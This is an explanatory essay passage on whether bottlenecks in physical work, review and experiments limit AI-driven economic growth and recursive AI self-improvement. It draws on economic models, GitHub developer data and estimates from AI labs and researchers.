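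One reason to expect a negative ρ comes from the economist William Baumol. He observed in 1967 that industries with rapid productivity growth, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while services whose productivity grows slowly take up more of it, a pattern economists call cost disease. People who can buy food at a tenth of the price do not eat ten times as much. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI and concluded that growth may depend on what is "essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of their model, machines take over a fixed fraction of the remaining tasks every year, and growth stays steady. That would help explain why growth has been fairly stable through two centuries of automation. They also found that growth could in principle become explosive if AI replaced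 people in producing ideas.

Charles Jones has developed this into an account of "weak links", in which the weakest task limits the output of a chain of complementary tasks. He first used the idea in 2011 to explain why some countries are so poor. A factory with good machines, for example, still produces little if the power keeps failing. According to the summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), AI can automate the production of both goods and ideas in a 2026 model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti, but the tasks that still depend on slowly improving labour hold growth back.

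The ceiling depends on how much of the economy the automated work makes up. With ρ at −1, if work that accounts for a share *s* of spending becomes unlimited, output rises to 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. If *s* is 2 percent, the gain is about 2 percent, and if *s* is a third, the gain is 50 percent. A machine could therefore write all the world's software for free and barely change total output, as long as nothing else changed.

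Neuroscientist Konrad Kording and economist Ioana Marinescu use a formula of the same family in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (2025). They wanted to reconcile the steady growth in most economists' models with the explosive growth that some computer scientists predict. Their model separates work that people can do remotely, by processing information, from physical work. AI can expand information work at the speed of computing, but the stock of buildings, machines and workers cannot grow that fast. More intelligence then brings smaller and smaller benefits, which they call intelligence saturation. In Penn Today, Kording gives the example of restacking a pile of books. A more intelligent person might do it faster, but hands need a certain minimum time to move the books.

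A very intelligent person might also build a machine to move the books. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, allowed for both effects in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He proposed estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much more a task yields when only intelligence increases. Among the limits he listed were slow experiments, missing data, laws and physical constraints. He guessed that millions of AI copies, each thinking much faster than a person, could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, a tenfold speed-up from a far larger increase in thinking. But he also expected intelligence to eventually get around many of these limits. In the formula, ρ might be strongly negative this year but much closer to zero over twenty years, once people or machines have redesigned the work.

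### Why scarce work may not stay scarce

The formula also shows what happens to pay. In a competitive market, a unit of physical work earns what one more unit would add to output. With ρ at −1 this is ½(*Y*/*P*)², which is 0.5 at the start. Once cognitive work is ten times as plentiful, it is

½ × 1.82² ≈ 1.65,

or 3.3 times as much. Physical work's share of all income rises from 50 to 91 percent. Anyone who can build a machine to do it now has far more to gain than before.

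If machines make a society's cognitive work ten times as plentiful while physical work stays at one, output rises from 1 to 1.82. If they then make physical work ten times as plentiful too, output rises to 10. Automating the first half of the economy therefore multiplies output by 1.82, and automating the second half multiplies it by a further 5.5.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses this to argue that slow automation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth. Imagine an economy of 100 equally important tasks, in which machines take over one task a year and multiply its output by 100. With ρ at −1, output after *n* years is

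1 / (*n*/100 × 1/100 + (1 − *n*/100)).

Output only doubles in the first fifty years. It reaches about nine times its original level by year 90 and a hundred times by year 100. Growth averages about 27 percent a year in the last ten years, although the rate of automation has not changed. Growth can therefore be disappointing for decades and explode later, provided that machines can eventually do every task.

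*Data-Driven Automation* (2026), by Maryam Farboodi, Andrew Koh and Anchi Xia, gives one reason to think the remaining tasks could be automated too. In its model, AI needs data about a task to do it well, and investing in a task produces more data about it. When tasks are complements, those with little data hold back the rest, so investors favour them and automation keeps advancing. When tasks are very easy to substitute, investors may instead keep putting money into whatever AI already does well, which could leave automation confined to a few tasks.

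High pay gives people a reason to automate a job, but rare jobs such as the furnace repair may still give machines too little to learn from. Some bottlenecks could remain even if every task were automated, because concrete takes time to set and a port may lack the land to expand.

The pay rise may also be smaller than the formula implies, because people who lose office jobs will look for physical ones. These new workers would have to share the same lorries and workshops, so each would add less than the workers already there. Stull (2025), in *How might AI shape the future of work?*, reports that in Kording and Marinescu's model wages may rise at first and fall later as automation spreads. Cheap labour would then weaken the incentive to build robots.

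Total output can understate how much work machines have taken over. Coey (2025) points out in *Beware arguments from cost disease* that slow overall growth is compatible with radical change in large parts of the economy and large improvements in living standards. For example, machines replaced most farm labour in rich countries, and their success made farming a small part of the economy. Machines could likewise replace much of the human labour in the economy without total output rising much.

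### Would AI trade with people or replace them?

A machine that is good at only some tasks can pay others to do the rest. J Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, argued in *Self-Improving AI: An Analysis* (2007) that a new AI would gain more from specialising and trading than from trying to improve every part of itself. It could sell the work it did best and buy chips, rather than compete with an entire industry by designing its own.

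Hall did not expect this to be slow. In his scenario, AI grows from the equivalent of 30,000 people to the equivalent of 5 billion in a decade, while the machines are still part of the wider economy. That is growth by a factor of about 167,000, or 3.3 each year.

A person and a machine can both gain from trade even if the machine is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can produce 100 designs or 10 repairs, while a person can produce one of either. To make one repair, the machine gives up ten designs, while the person gives up only one. If the machine trades five designs for each repair, it saves five designs, and the person gets five designs for an hour's work instead of one. Economists call this comparative advantage.

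Sotala replies that fast machines would come to trade mainly with one another. The person in the example takes an hour to do the repair, so the machine gains only if it can do other work in the meantime. If it has to stop and wait, it loses 100 designs to save five.

The ability to copy machines also matters, because comparative advantage takes their number as given. At five designs a repair, buying ten repairs from people costs 50 designs. A second machine could do those ten repairs in an hour, so the owner will buy one if owning and running it costs less than 50 designs an hour. People could lower their price to just over one design a repair, and then the machine would have to cost less than about ten designs an hour. Trade would continue, but people might not earn enough from it to live on.

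Hall's figures give a rough idea of when this could begin to matter. If machines traded with people and with other machines in proportion to the size of each group, 30,000 machines among eight billion people would trade almost entirely with people. With 5 billion machines, about 38 percent of their trade would be with other machines, and after another year of growth at the same rate, about 68 percent. They would still need people for anything that no machine could supply, so how soon they could stop dealing with people depends on robots, mines and chip plants.

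The economist Robin Hanson made a related argument in a long debate with Yudkowsky that began in 2008. Hanson holds that growth comes mostly from many small innovations spread across the economy. Most of them are useful only alongside innovations made elsewhere, and good ideas leak to competitors or are sold to them. It would therefore be hard for a single AI project to pull far ahead. This argument is about who shares in the growth and does not imply that growth will be slow. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagined an economy of simulated human minds that doubled in size every month or so.

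Vinding takes the same view of innovation and concludes that people who ask whether an intelligence explosion is possible should instead ask whether the economy can grow explosively. He doubts that it can, because world growth has slowed since the 1960s. But this question supports his doubt less than it seems to, because an economy-wide explosion could include millions of machines and every factory they could buy.

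Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, applies a similar idea to AI companies, which he says have increasingly concentrated on coding and AI research. He disputes the common view that automating this research would soon lead to AI with superhuman ability in every field, because he thinks general skill depends on slow and costly use in the real world. If so, a company that automated its laboratory would still need hospitals, building sites and law firms to try its systems and show where they failed.

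### More code, but not many more programs

Software is one of the best places to test for bottlenecks, because programmers took up AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same week of the previous year. They chose the earlier year because developers who appear not to use AI today may be using it privately.

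The tools fall into three generations: autocomplete, which suggests code as someone types; agents that edit files while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and return a finished change for review. The table shows activity after developers had adopted all three, with activity before adoption set at 1.

| Stage of work | Activity |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
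| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The 180 percent rise in commits shrinks to 50 percent for projects and 30 percent for releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still have to do in reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the effort at the next, so ρ is −3. If both inputs had equal weight, even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 26 percent. If code had 90 percent of the weight, the maximum increase would be about 115 percent.

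The comparison was not randomised, and developers may adopt an agent just as they start an ambitious project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They also found that their estimates changed when major models launched. The results leave out most software that companies write for their own use, so they could miss, for example, the benefit a bank gets from a better internal program.

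They also looked at four places where people get applications, including Apple's and Google's stores. The number of new applications had risen since mid-2025 in all four, to varying degrees, but total use of new applications in their first three months had not risen in any of them. A growing share of the new applications had almost no users. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have had time to find them, and the data can't distinguish between the two. In either case, writing software no longer limits how much new software people use.

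The developers' tools changed quickly during the study, from 2022 to 2026, and each generation's output entered the chain at a later stage. An agent that submits a finished change leaves fewer stages for people than one that suggests a line of code. If later agents could review and release programs reliably, the ceiling would rise. The 30 percent figure therefore reflects where people are still needed, which may change within two years.

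### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies also want to automate their own research, which would test the bottleneck argument in a field where machines seem best able to overcome bottlenecks. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic had not yet found a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, so the share of work led by AI had grown much faster than the pace of progress.

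Other measures of activity have also risen rapidly. In figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, each engineer merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code also rose more than any other measure in the GitHub study, but there they were a poor guide to releases. Anthropic also measured something closer to research itself, which is how often its models make better choices than human researchers about what to do next in AI research. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time, against 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

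*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong this loop would have to be to keep progress accelerating without any growth in staff or computing. It multiplies three effects: those of research effort on algorithms, of better algorithms on models, and of better models on research effort. Each round of improvement produces a larger one if the product is above 1 and a smaller one if it is below 1.

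For the first effect they use 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. They measure the second on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines models' results on many tests. A 1 percent gain in the efficiency of algorithms adds about 0.065 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if one extra point raises research effort by more than

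1/6.5 ≈ 15 percent.

They had almost no direct evidence on the third effect, so they made a rough estimate. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than a model from February 2025, when any benefit was uncertain. Spread evenly over those points, the gain is

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. On these numbers, a 1 percent improvement in algorithms leads to a further 0.56 percent, then 0.32 percent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 percent. A loop of this strength could more than double the pace of progress as long as staff and computing kept growing. A doubled pace would therefore not prove that the loop could sustain itself.

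The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably exaggerated. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Over the same 16 points, those gains would average only 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly 3.5 to 7 times as strong to sustain itself. But if the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, the average over those points would be 19 percent per point, above the threshold. The 16-point average does not show which rate is closer to the present one, but Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is growing. In a note on the work (METR, 2026), two of them call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

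Naam is more doubtful. His September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself, although he admits that forecasters have often underestimated AI. His range overlaps with the one that METR's survey would imply. Noahpinion's article *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports that he also argued that AI could automate only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that there was no sign yet of faster progress. The same article describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who found that progress was faster but that each unit of it cost more than the last.

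Newer evidence suggests that progress has sped up. Noahpinion quotes a METR report, based on Anthropic's internal data, which found that progress had accelerated in late 2025 and that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, "perhaps ≈80%". Outsiders cannot check the report because it relies on Anthropic's private index of capability. Woodhouse, in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming*, reports that Anthropic has since acknowledged that its pace could be twice that of 2024–2025. If so, the September finding is already out of date, though an acknowledged possibility is weaker evidence than a measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of fully automated AI research arriving in 2027 at somewhat below even, and worries that some people have overreacted to the report.

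Even a loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. Researchers need computers for experiments as well as ideas. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is that OpenAI spent about 90 percent of its 2024 research computing on experiments and other work outside final training runs. They also consider a system that has to run two algorithms, one after the other, where AI can improve only the second. If the computing costs of the two add up, overall efficiency *A* satisfies

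1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

This has the same form as the formula for cognitive and physical work with ρ at −1. If the two algorithms start out using equal resources, perfecting the second can at most double efficiency. Progress would come in a spurt that ended when the first algorithm became the bottleneck, unless AI learned to improve that one too.

Time can also limit the loop. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by Toby Ord, shows that progress can become infinitely fast in theory only if the time each cycle takes shrinks rapidly towards zero. Otherwise, progress may still be faster than exponential. Training a model takes time, and so does any experiment that has to wait for something outside a computer.

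Faster AI research won't necessarily speed up growth in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and think the narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first. Tasks whose results can be checked quickly and automatically, such as programming and mathematics, would benefit most. They cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues in which about nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. Executives may not notice small gains, and their forecasts may prove as poor as earlier forecasts about AI.
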